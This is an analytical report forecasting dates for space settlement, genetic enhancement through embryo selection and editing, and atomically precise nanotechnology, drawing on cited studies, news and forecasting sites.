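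Estimates of the smallest viable population vary because they measure different things. Salotti's figure of 110 is based on the labour a settlement needs. In a 2018 simulation of a 6,300-year voyage, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi found that 98 people could avoid dangerous inbreeding if they followed strict rules about who had children with whom. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 people for such a voyage, to leave a margin for epidemics and accidents. Frozen sperm and embryos could lower the genetic minimum. But a settlement that had to supply itself would also need to make computer chips and medicines, which take long chains of specialised factories on Earth, so Musk's estimate of a million is the most relevant to self-sufficiency.

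### The Moon and Mars programmes in late 2026

Starship first reached orbit on a flight launched on 28 September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Targets Nov. 13 for Starship Flight 15 Double Catch* (2026). On the next flight it released 26 Starlink satellites, and on 14 November the launch tower's arms caught the returning upper stage after more than 22 hours. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster as well, but Infostart's *Történelmet írt a SpaceX, épségben visszatért a Starship* (2026) reported that a guidance and navigation fault shut the booster down and that it exploded after falling into the Gulf. SpaceX has caught boosters and an upper stage, but never both from the same flight, and the target of $185 depends on reusing both many times.

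Refuelling in orbit matters just as much for the Moon and Mars. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (February 2026) noted repeated delays to the first transfer of propellant between ships.

Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 on NASA's Artemis II mission. In an October update, NASA (2026) said it plans to keep Artemis III in Earth orbit in 2027, where the crew will practise docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, and to land people on the Moon with Artemis IV in 2028.

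NASA then wants to build a base on the Moon. FOX 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?* (2026) describes three phases that would deliver 4 tonnes of cargo by 2029, another 60 by 2032 and 150 after that. The total of 214 tonnes is about half the mass of the International Space Station. The target date is 2033 in WDBO's *NASA aims to establish a permanent inhabited lunar base by 2033*, while MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year* (2026) reports that NASA official Lori Glaze expected a long-term human presence by the mid-2030s.

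China plans to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030 while a third stays in lunar orbit. One Long March 10 rocket will send the lander ahead and a second will launch the crew to meet it, according to Global Times' *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (2026). The lander will first fly without a crew, according to Universe Today's *China Unveils Their Plan for a Crewed Moon Landing* (2026).

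SpaceX now puts the Moon before Mars. In January 2025 Musk called the Moon "a distraction", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*. In February 2026 he put his Moon city first and said that Mars would take more than twenty years. Samaa TV reported his argument that engineers can learn from mistakes much faster on the Moon, because a ship can leave every ten days and arrive in two, while the trip to Mars takes six months and is possible only every 26 months. The June filing likewise treats the Moon as a stepping stone to Mars.

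The change makes sense for engineering, but it makes self-sufficiency harder to reach. The Moon has very little carbon and nitrogen, which crops and people need, and most of its surface is dark for two weeks at a time. Mars has both elements in its air and a day almost as long as Earth's.

### Musk's dates and the Weinersmiths' objections

Musk's target dates for Mars have slipped by about a year for each year that passes. In 2020 he said people might land there by 2026. He later planned five uncrewed ships for 2026 and a crew for 2028, and in February 2026 he expected the first flights to leave in about five to seven years. But he has also achieved things that many engineers doubted, including routinely reusing boosters, so his plans are a better guide to what SpaceX will attempt than to when it will succeed.

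The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith make the fullest case against early settlement in *A City on Mars* (2023). They began as enthusiasts and changed their minds during their research. They accept that rockets are getting cheaper but think transport was never the only obstacle. Scientists know too little about pregnancy and childhood in low gravity to justify having children there, and few people have studied sealed farms at a useful scale. The Weinersmiths also found no export likely to pay for a town on Mars.

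Their legal argument is less familiar. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but lawyers disagree about what companies may take and keep. The most useful places on the Moon, such as polar craters with ice and ridges with near-constant sunlight, are few and small. A rush for them could bring nuclear powers into conflict, so settlement might create the kind of danger it is meant to protect against. The Weinersmiths also point out that Earth would still be a better home than Mars after a nuclear war or severe climate change. They recommend decades of research before a large group moves all at once.

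Robert Zubrin, an engineer who founded the Mars Society, makes the opposite case in *The New World on Mars* (2024). He expects settlers to make a living by selling inventions. Workers would be so scarce that settlers would have to develop better robots and crops, which they could license on Earth. He also expects many small cities to compete for immigrants, which would push them to govern well. The competition argument has some force once there are several cities and cheap tickets between them. The argument about inventions is weaker, because a company that wants better robots can hire engineers on Earth without paying to keep them alive on Mars.

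Musk has a different reason for haste, which is that civilisation may be able to reach Mars for only a short time, and nobody knows when that time will end. This is a fair reply to a plan that takes generations, but the figures for mass and food weaken it, because they suggest that even a settlement started soon would depend on Earth for most of a century.

Supporters of early missions also argue that sending people is the only way to learn whether they can live in space permanently. The Weinersmiths don't object to research bases, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Breeding mice for several generations in a rotating laboratory at Martian gravity would test the biggest medical unknown, reproduction in low gravity, without putting children at risk. Until someone runs this experiment, neither side can be confident about the date of a self-sustaining settlement.

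### Forecasts and a usable date

The forecasting website Metaculus combines the predictions of volunteers. These are its estimates for the milestones, all made before Starship reached orbit and before Musk shifted his focus to the Moon.

| Milestone | Estimate | Date of estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settlement on the Moon lasting one year | August 2040 | October 2024 |
| First people on Mars | January 2044 | October 2025 |
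| First baby born away from Earth | 2061 | March 2024 |
| Sustainable presence off Earth by 2100 | 40 percent | November 2025 |

The Moon date comes from Metaculus itself, and the Mars date appeared beside a user's question, *When will the first tourist land on Mars?* (Kostas, 2022). The year for the first birth comes from a set of forecasts that Arepo (2024) copied from the site. The last figure comes from another user's question, *Will humans have a sustainable off-world presence by 2100?* (Pshyeah, 2018), which 626 people had answered. About 4,400 forecasters put the chance at only 0.1 percent in *Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?* (Greg, 2016).

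The estimate for 2100 fell from 70 percent in March 2024 to 60 percent on Metaculus that October and 52 percent in January 2025. More people joined over this period, so the fall may partly reflect a change in who was forecasting. Whatever the cause, an estimate that moves this much in under two years is a weak guide to events 75 years away.

Individual experts also tend to expect settlement in the second half of the century or later. *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* (2019) is the most doubtful, but it quotes the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who expected large numbers of people to be living in self-sustaining Martian towns in 50 to 100 years. Dyson, who had dropped space travel from his list in 1999, told a symposium in 2013 that people would settle several places in the solar system by 2085. File 770's *Starship Century Symposium* reports that he based this date on the time between Columbus's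 first voyage and the Plymouth colony. But the Plymouth settlers had breathable air, and they survived partly because local people taught them to grow maize.

A presence off Earth can be sustainable while it still receives supplies, so the chance of a self-sustaining settlement by 2100 should be lower than 40 percent. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people live permanently on the Moon or Mars by 2060, a 60 percent chance that children can grow up healthy there, a 30 percent chance that someone then pays for a large town, and a 50 percent chance that the town can make everything it needs by 2100. The product is about 7 percent. If capable robots raised the last two chances to 60 and 80 percent, it would be about 23 percent.

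These inputs are guesses, but around 10 percent by 2100 is a reasonable estimate for a ranking. The chance by 2040 is close to zero, because even on Musk's timetable, Mars would barely have its first town by then.

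## Setting a milestone and a date for genetic engineering

Genetic engineering has at least four uses: treating patients, altering crops and microbes, selecting embryos, and editing the germline to enhance future children. These differ greatly in size and timing. Doctors already edit patients' cells, farmers have grown engineered crops since the 1990s, and several companies sell embryo selection. As far as anyone knows, nobody has yet edited an embryo to make a child more intelligent or longer-lived.

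### Patients, crops and microbes

In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, the first treatment to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Doctors take blood-forming cells from a patient with sickle cell disease, edit them to make a form of haemoglobin that mostly disappears after infancy, and put them back. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that doctors first used it on a patient's immune cells in 2022, to treat a British teenager with leukaemia. Eight other children and two adults have since had the same treatment, and in 2025 doctors used base editing on a baby with a rare and dangerous genetic disease.

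Such treatments reach few people because they cost so much. In Hurt's *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (2026), the physician and lawyer Ellen Wright Clayton puts the price at two to four million dollars per person and doubts that the United States will pay it for everyone with sickle cell disease.

Even if doctors could cure every cancer cheaply, life expectancy in a rich country would rise by only about three years, because most of the survivors would be old and would soon die of something else. A transformative treatment would have to slow ageing itself, so that heart disease, cancer and dementia all came later. Biologists have lengthened the lives of worms and mice by changing single genes, but nobody has done this in people.

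Engineered microbes already work in closed tanks, as Dyson expected, and have made human insulin since 1982. Engineered crops cover roughly 200 million hectares, more than a tenth of the world's cropland. In a 2014 review, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that these crops had raised yields by 22 percent on average. But farming accounts for about 4 percent of world economic output, so a gain of that size on every farm would directly add less than 1 percent to the total. Engineered germs could have far larger effects, though these fall under the risk of catastrophe.

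The remaining large claims are about enhancing people, by extending healthy life or raising cognitive ability. Cognitive ability gets more attention because a cleverer person may make discoveries that help everyone else, while a longer life mainly benefits the person living it.

### How embryo selection works

A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often has several embryos to choose from. The clinic takes a few cells from each, a laboratory reads the DNA, and a company calculates a polygenic score for a trait. The score adds up small positive or negative amounts for many places in the genome where people's DNA differs. Each amount depends on how strongly the embryo's version was associated with the trait in earlier studies of many thousands of people. The couple then asks the clinic to implant the embryo with the highest score.

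The usual measure of a score's accuracy is the share of variance it predicts, which is the square of its correlation with the trait. A score that correlates 0.4 with IQ predicts 16 percent of the variance, and everything else about a person's genes and life accounts for the rest.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, worked out how much a couple can expect to gain by choosing the top-scoring embryo over an average one:

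gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × r × √(ln n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), r is the score's correlation with the trait, and n is the number of embryos. The approximation comes out somewhat high when there are few embryos. Their model also implies a more exact version:

gain = E(n) × r × σ ÷ √2

E(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because the scores of embryos from the same parents have only half the variance found in the population.

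The most accurate polygenic score for cognitive ability so far comes from Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening. Its preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, reports that the score predicts 16.4 percent of the variance in a test of reasoning, a correlation of about 0.405. A typical IVF cycle gives five usable embryos, and choosing the one with the highest score instead of one at random would give an expected gain of about 5 IQ points (1.16 × 0.405 × 15 ÷ 1.41).

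Academic scores are less accurate. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores can predict at most 11 percent among unrelated people. King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* reports about 12 percent by early adulthood, in a study that followed more than 10,000 people from age two.

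The most often quoted estimates come from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). The blog post *My simulated sister is smarter than me* (2016) cites their table as giving an average gain of 4.2 IQ points from choosing the best of two embryos and 11.5 from the best of ten. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the embryos' genetic potential for IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points and that parents know each embryo's potential exactly. In the formula above, this is the same as using a score that predicts half of all variance in IQ.

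| Basis for the score | Variance predicted | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Lin and colleagues | 11% | 4.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Herasight | 16.4% | 5.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The table applies the exact formula to each score. Shulman and Bostrom's figures are best treated as an upper limit. Herasight's score predicts about a third as much variance as they assumed but already gives more than half the gain they estimated, because the gain grows with the square root of the variance predicted.

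Extra embryos help even less. Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing from 1,000 embryos yields only about 1.7 times the gain of choosing from ten. The exact formula gives 2.1 times, still little for a hundred times as many embryos.

Real couples would gain less than the table suggests, because the best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant or may miscarry. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score of 2016, the expected gain from ten embryos was about 3 points, but the estimates for the two groups were only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

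No couple can count on getting the average result either. Karavani and colleagues found that in large families, averaging ten grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was actually the tallest only a quarter of the time. Without a genetic score, a child's IQ would usually fall within about 29 points of the expected value. A score as good as Herasight's narrows this only to 27 points.

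### Repeated selection and lab-grown eggs

Shulman and Bostrom also described a way to fit several generations of selection into a few years:

1. Score a set of embryos and keep the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the gains are large, then implant the final embryos.

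If each round chose the best of ten embryos with Herasight's score, five rounds would add about 33 IQ points. With Shulman and Bostrom's perfect information, the total would be about 58. Both totals are too high, because selection reduces the genetic variation left for later rounds and a score becomes less accurate as the DNA is reshuffled. Even so, the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes gains of several standard deviations as possible in theory.

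Parents might not want the result. Avoiding inbreeding would require starting with many donors or using much of the selection to remove harmful genes. The children would then be less closely related to the people raising them.

Lab-grown eggs could raise the gain even without repetition. If a couple could make 500 embryos from their own skin cells, the embryo ranked best by Herasight's score would be about 13 points above their average, and it would be fully their child.

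More than a decade ago, Japanese researchers grew eggs from mouse stem cells and bred healthy pups from them. Doing the same with human cells has been much harder. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made 82 human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs, but only about 9 percent reached the age at which clinics implant embryos, and these had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg for each egg it makes, so it cannot supply hundreds.

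Katsuhiko Hayashi, who led much of the mouse work, said in 2025 that he was about seven years from making human eggs and sperm in the laboratory. According to the EA Forum, the median Metaculus forecast in late 2024 was that the first live birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm would happen in the mid-2030s. Repeated selection would still be a long way off after one healthy birth, because the whole cycle must work safely several times in a row. Human cloning is a discouraging precedent, since many people expected it soon after Dolly the sheep and, as far as anyone knows, it has never happened.

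### The wait for children to grow up

A child from an embryo chosen today will be born in 2027, turn 18 in 2045 and reach 40, a common age for a scientist's best-known work, in 2067. Better laboratory methods can't shorten this wait, so embryo selection won't affect what adults can do by 2040.

Few births are affected at first. IVF accounts for roughly half a percent of births worldwide and under 3 percent in the United States, and most IVF patients don't choose embryos by polygenic score. Gwern doubts that IVF could ever account for more than about 10 percent of American births, because the process is so unpleasant.

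Suppose, generously, that parents select 1 percent of all children born from 2027 on, and that each of these children gains 5 IQ points. By 2060, people born between 2027 and 2042 will be about a third of those aged 18 to 65, so about 0.3 percent of workers would have gained those points. The average IQ of all workers would have risen by less than 0.02 points. By comparison, *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that average scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century without genetic change.

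A 5-point gain in a group's average score nearly triples the number of its members who score above 145. But if the group is 1 percent of a generation, the number of such people in the whole generation rises by less than 2 percent. Selection would become important only if it were both much stronger and much more common.

Demand could change quickly. In surveys cited on the EA Forum, between 13 and 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose sharply.

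### Screening and editing in late 2026

The first child whose parents had used polygenic scores was born in 2020. Companies such as Herasight and Nucleus now include IQ in the scores they sell, while Orchid, another American firm, limits its scores to disease.

Checking these companies' claims requires comparing siblings. A score can look accurate among strangers partly because it identifies families with good schools and high incomes, but that doesn't help in choosing between two embryos from the same family. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a blog post comparing the firms' claimed reductions in disease risk, stresses this problem.

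Independent tests have been discouraging so far. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a September 2026 study of breast-cancer scores, compared choosing embryos by score with choosing them by the usual grading of embryo quality. The chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and the study does not support using the scores alone in routine care. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls such screening experimental because most of the evidence comes from models. Nobody can yet test IQ claims on children born from screened embryos because the oldest are still very young.

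Editing is at an earlier stage. The original form of CRISPR sometimes destroyed whole chromosomes in human embryos. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, reported that base editing had caused no detectable chromosome damage. The team had found that messenger RNA, the usual way to deliver the editor, harmed early embryos, so they delivered the editor as a protein. According to Hurt, they still consider it too early for use in patients.

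Several start-ups want to go further. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a visit to Origin Genomics in New York, which tests its editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and names Preventive in San Francisco as a competitor. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* adds Bootstrap Bio. It also reports that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and that one of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin. These firms talk mainly about preventing disease, but at a 2025 Berkeley meeting of investors, companies and scientists, Undark found clear interest in engineering smarter and stronger people.

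According to Hunt, 70 countries have laws against germline editing. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would produce a gene-edited baby. Embryo selection faces far fewer legal barriers. No federal law stops American parents from selecting embryos by IQ score, but British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved.

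### Objections and replies

Family advantages account for part of a score's accuracy, according to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*. If they made up a quarter of the correlation, the gain of 5 points would fall to 3.75. Herasight replies that it tested 4,642 sibling pairs and found its score more accurate than earlier ones within families too. This is the right kind of test, but the company sells the score, so an outside group should repeat it. Scores also work best in people whose ancestry resembles that of the participants in the original studies, according to *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening*, so parents from other populations should expect a smaller gain.

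Critics also say that the gain is too small to matter. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos, and notes that one person's results on two IQ tests differ by about 8. This is a good reason for a couple not to pay much, but testing errors average out over a large group, so the difference between tests is little guide to the effect on a society. *How to Make Superbabies*, which is enthusiastic about enhancement, arrives at the same 6 points and concludes that selection is too weak and that parents will need editing.

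Editing for ability requires changing the variants that affect it, and scientists mostly don't know which ones those are. A polygenic score avoids this problem because it can use any marker that people tend to inherit along with those variants. Each edit would also have very little effect. If one edit added a quarter of a point, a gain of 15 points would take 60 safe edits in one embryo, and current experiments make very few.

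Common diseases may be easier, because a few variants have larger effects. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in 2025 that fairly few edits could greatly reduce the risk of heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and diabetes, and predicted that such editing would be feasible within three decades. They assumed that scientists will have solved most of the difficulty, which is finding the right variants and changing them safely.

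Genes that raise ability might cause other harms. Gwern answers that variants linked to intelligence tend to go with less disease, though autism is a known exception. A company can also score several traits together and reject embryos with high risks. The worry about extreme gains is harder to answer. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Nobody knows whether the effects of genes keep adding up that far outside the human range. Chicken breeding shows that selection can go a long way. Modern meat chickens grow to about four times the weight of those from the 1950s, but many have bad legs and weak hearts.

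The start-ups' motives are also disputed. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies this and says she only wants to help people have healthy children. Most couples who carry a serious mutation can already avoid passing it on by choosing an unaffected embryo, which supports Urnov's suspicion. But one couple who donated embryos to Origin went through several rounds of IVF, got a single healthy embryo and lost the pregnancy. For people like them, safe embryo editing would be useful even if nobody used it for enhancement. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, who thinks such techniques may help people one day, worries that Origin is giving families false hope and that a hasty mistake would set back the whole field.

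### A usable milestone

A good milestone for genetic engineering would be at least 1,000 children aged ten or older who score on average 15 IQ points above siblings born without selection or editing. Requiring a measured result makes this better than "the first enhanced baby", which a company could claim today based on a predicted gain of 5 points. Longer life is a worse test because nobody could confirm it for most of a century.

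Ordinary embryo selection can't raise IQ by 15 points. Choosing among 500 embryos made from lab-grown eggs could, if the genetic score used to rank them predicts about a quarter of the variance in IQ. If the first birth from such eggs comes in 2035 and doctors need ten more years to trust the method, children selected this way could be born from 2045 and pass the test in the late 2050s. They would start work around 2070.

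Every step could fail or take longer, so the chance of reaching the milestone by 2100 is about 30 percent. This combines three rough guesses: a 75 percent chance that lab-grown eggs become safe by 2060, a 60 percent chance that the scores prove accurate enough between siblings, and a 70 percent chance that enough parents use them in a country that allows it. The chance by 2040 is zero, because a child would have to be born by 2030 to pass the test by then.

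A treatment that slowed ageing in adults would avoid the wait for a new generation to grow up. It could in principle change the world before 2050, but no one has yet shown that any candidate works in people.

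## Setting a milestone and a date for nanotechnology

Most of what people now call nanotechnology is not a step toward atomically precise manufacturing, so its progress is a poor guide to when a molecular factory might arrive. Genetic engineering differs in this respect, because choosing and editing embryos are steps toward inherited enhancement.

### One word for two fields

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which he imagined tiny "assemblers" that could build almost anything from molecules. He developed the idea more carefully in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis. Other scientists used the word for any work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. The US government adopted this broad meaning for its National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2000. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks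 from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the initiative's 2015 budget was more than $1.5 billion, but nobody was running a focused programme to build what Drexler had described.

The two meanings of "nanotechnology" caused confusion in Washington. The New Atlantis reported that politicians pictured Drexler's molecular manufacturing when they discussed the industry's potential, while the industry had more modest aims, such as stain-free trousers. Drexler has since complained that others "hijacked" the word to pay for research on materials.

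The relevant evidence for or against Drexler's molecular factories is whether anyone can push reactive molecules into chosen positions and get the intended bonds, quickly and with very few mistakes. Sunscreen manufacturers make zinc oxide particles by the tonne without controlling where individual atoms go. Chip factories come closer because they follow a digital design, but they print patterns with light, and their smallest features are dozens of atoms wide. Sales of both products could grow tenfold without bringing a molecular factory any nearer, and a new nanomaterial that disappoints its investors is no evidence against Drexler's machines.

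### Drexler's factory

Drexler's "nanofactory" would be about the size of a desktop machine or larger. It would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, and follow a data file, as a 3D printer does:

1. Tiny devices bind the right molecules from the raw material.
2. Conveyors carry the molecules to a positioning arm.
3. The arm presses each molecule against a chosen spot, to within about 0.1 nanometres (less than the width of most atoms), and a bond forms there.
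4. Larger arms join the small parts into bigger ones.

Drexler calls the third step mechanosynthesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid collide at random, and chemists rely on some parts being more reactive than others. In the factory, the arm controls which parts meet.

Drexler claimed that each device could perform more than a million operations a second. An arm a millionth as long moves a millionth as far with each stroke, so at the same speed it can make a million times as many strokes. He also expected each reaction to be as reliable as a switching operation in a computer.

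One device would still be useless by itself. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a device that placed a million of them a second would take more than a trillion years. Meeting Drexler's target of assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ such devices working at once. The only practical way to get that many is for the devices to make more devices.

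If a factory can make its own weight in products in 2.8 hours, and those products include all of its parts, the number of factories can double every 2.8 hours. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (Snodin, 2022) sets a lower bar for a technology with large consequences: a system that makes its own weight in products every three days, for no more than $1,000 a kilogram. Growth from a one-kilogram factory would be very fast at either rate.

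| Doublings | Total mass of factories | Time at Drexler's rate | Time at Snodin's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 tonne | 28 hours | 30 days |
| 20 | 1,000 tonnes | 2.3 days | 60 days |
| 30 | 1 million tonnes | 3.5 days | 90 days |

Energy would slow this down long before the last row. Suppose a kilogram of factory takes as much energy to make as a kilogram of aluminium, about 50 megajoules. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes in 2.8 hours would then require 5 gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. The owners would also need land, raw materials and a way to remove the heat.

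Fast copying is physically possible, since some bacteria copy themselves in under an hour. But bacteria can't build a jet engine or a computer chip, whereas Drexler claimed his factories could make everything modern industry makes and more.

### The debate with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 and campaigned for government spending on nanotechnology. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". Their argument ended with an exchange of four letters in Chemical & Engineering News, published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

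Smalley first argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom around a reaction. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space and would stick to whatever they carried. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley answered that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, but the ribosome is a good counterexample to that too.

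Drexler also had the better of the next exchange, over the comparison with enzymes. Smalley wrote that enzymes work in water and so cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. To get equally precise chemistry without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reacting molecules could do the work of a solvent, and chemists already make semiconductors and diamond from vapour. In Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), he added that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

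Smalley also asked how a machine would detect errors and replace damaged parts. Drexler called this a systems engineering problem that computers, safety margins and spare parts could solve. Factories handle faults this way, but nobody had built even one of the devices that such a system would have to manage.

Smalley's best objection, in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together controls only a few of the many ways their atoms can move, so the wrong reaction will follow most of the time. He doubted that more than a very few reactions could work reliably. Drexler had already written that an engineer who gets the wrong product can change the conditions or choose another target. That is true, but only experiments could show whether enough reactions work reliably for a factory to make all its own parts.

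Smalley and Drexler were also arguing about public opinion. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots and worried that the field would lose public support because of such fears. Drexler thought a country that dismissed the technology would be disarming itself.

### What the National Academies could and could not calculate

Congress asked the US National Academies whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules join without guidance as water molecules do when water freezes, could work as a manufacturing method. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the government's nanotechnology programme, judged it feasible for materials and for devices such as medical sensors, which companies already made this way.

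The committee doubted that simple self-assembly could produce very complex objects, because it cannot correct errors. If one joint in a thousand goes wrong, a structure with 100 joints will come out perfect about 90 percent of the time, but one with 10,000 joints only about once in 22,000 attempts.

The committee then considered factories of the kind Drexler proposed, which would need very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy to make large objects. According to Open Philanthropy's account, the committee did not identify a specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. It still concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. An engineer can calculate whether a gear made of carbon atoms would hold together and turn, but it is much harder to calculate whether any sequence of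 reactions would build it. The committee recommended funding experiments to link the theory to real results.

It also roughly projected that chipmakers, who were then working with 90-nanometre features, would reach single atoms in about 40 years, or the mid-2040s, if they kept halving the smallest feature size every five years. That would be atomic precision in flat patterns on silicon, which is far short of a factory.

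Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, when it said it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that the Royal Society had discussed the idea on only two pages, and had mainly addressed the looser version in *Engines of Creation*.

### Dated estimates

Kurzweil (2003) predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that molecular assembly would provide effective tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s, but this has not happened.

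Open Philanthropy interviewed five people for its 2015 review. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who ran research at a small nanotechnology organisation, thought nanotechnology powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. The decade has passed, but neither condition was met, so the forecast remains untested. The other three, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone, expected it to take longer. All five thought that people who followed the field closely would probably know in advance that it was coming, unless a government developed it in secret.

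Snodin gives the most detailed probabilities. He has a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology but describes his numbers as unstable guesses. His estimates cover any technology that could meet his criteria for throughput and cost, whether or not it uses Drexler's design.

| Question | Snodin's guess |
| --- | --- |
| Is it possible in principle? | 20 to 70 percent |
| Median date, if it is possible | 2110 |
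| Arrival by 2040 | 4 to 5 percent |
| Arrival by 2040 without transformative AI first | 1 to 2 percent |

Most of the 2040 figure depends on AI. Snodin multiplied a 16 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50 percent chance that the technology is possible, and a 40 percent chance that AI would then deliver it in time. The product is about 3 percent. If the chance of transformative AI were 50 percent instead, the product would be 10 percent.

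He based his low figure for a world without such AI mainly on how slowly the field had advanced, judging that in 35 years researchers had made perhaps a tenth of the progress needed. He also cited Hanson's 2013 guess that the technology would take roughly 100 to 300 years, which would put it after 2100.

### Laboratory results in 2025 and 2026

The best new evidence comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. According to the biography of one of its scientists in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, it grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. For years its researchers filed patents instead of publishing papers. In August 2025, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a post by one of them, announced their first academic paper on the experiments.

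Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report the most advanced result. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny current. The CBN team turned this around. They stood tall molecules on a flat surface, used each one as a tip, and built on a silicon chip held above them. Each molecule carried a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The team worked at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), in these steps:

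1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip with pulses of voltage, which left two reactive spots.
2. They removed the iodine to expose the carbon pair.
3. They lined the molecule up with the spots, switched off the voltage and brought the two surfaces together in steps of 0.05 nanometres.
4. The carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the carbon pair broke away from its molecule and stayed on the chip.

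This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team placed nine pairs in an X and added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. The hardest step, which completed two such chains side by side, succeeded 84 percent of the time.

This is strong evidence against the broadest form of Smalley's last objection. Simple pushing on a dry surface produced the intended reaction most of the time. But the team had to prepare each spot first and added only one kind of building block. The list of reliable reactions has grown since 2003 but is still very short.

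The error rate is also far too high for manufacturing. At a 93 percent success rate per step, a sequence of 100 steps would be perfect about once in 1,400 attempts. To make a million-step part perfectly 99 percent of the time, a machine that could not repair its mistakes would need to make fewer than one error in a hundred million steps. The speed is even further from what manufacturing needs. One of Drexler's devices would place nine carbon pairs in about nine millionths of a second, whereas the CBN team needed a fresh molecule and a series of images for each pair. Other laboratories also need to repeat the work, since the company has a stake in the result.

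Few other groups share the company's goal. The roadmap by Phark (2025) reviews methods for building structures atom by atom for quantum physics and quantum technologies. A quantum device may need only a few well-placed atoms, so its builders have little reason to pursue the speed a factory requires.

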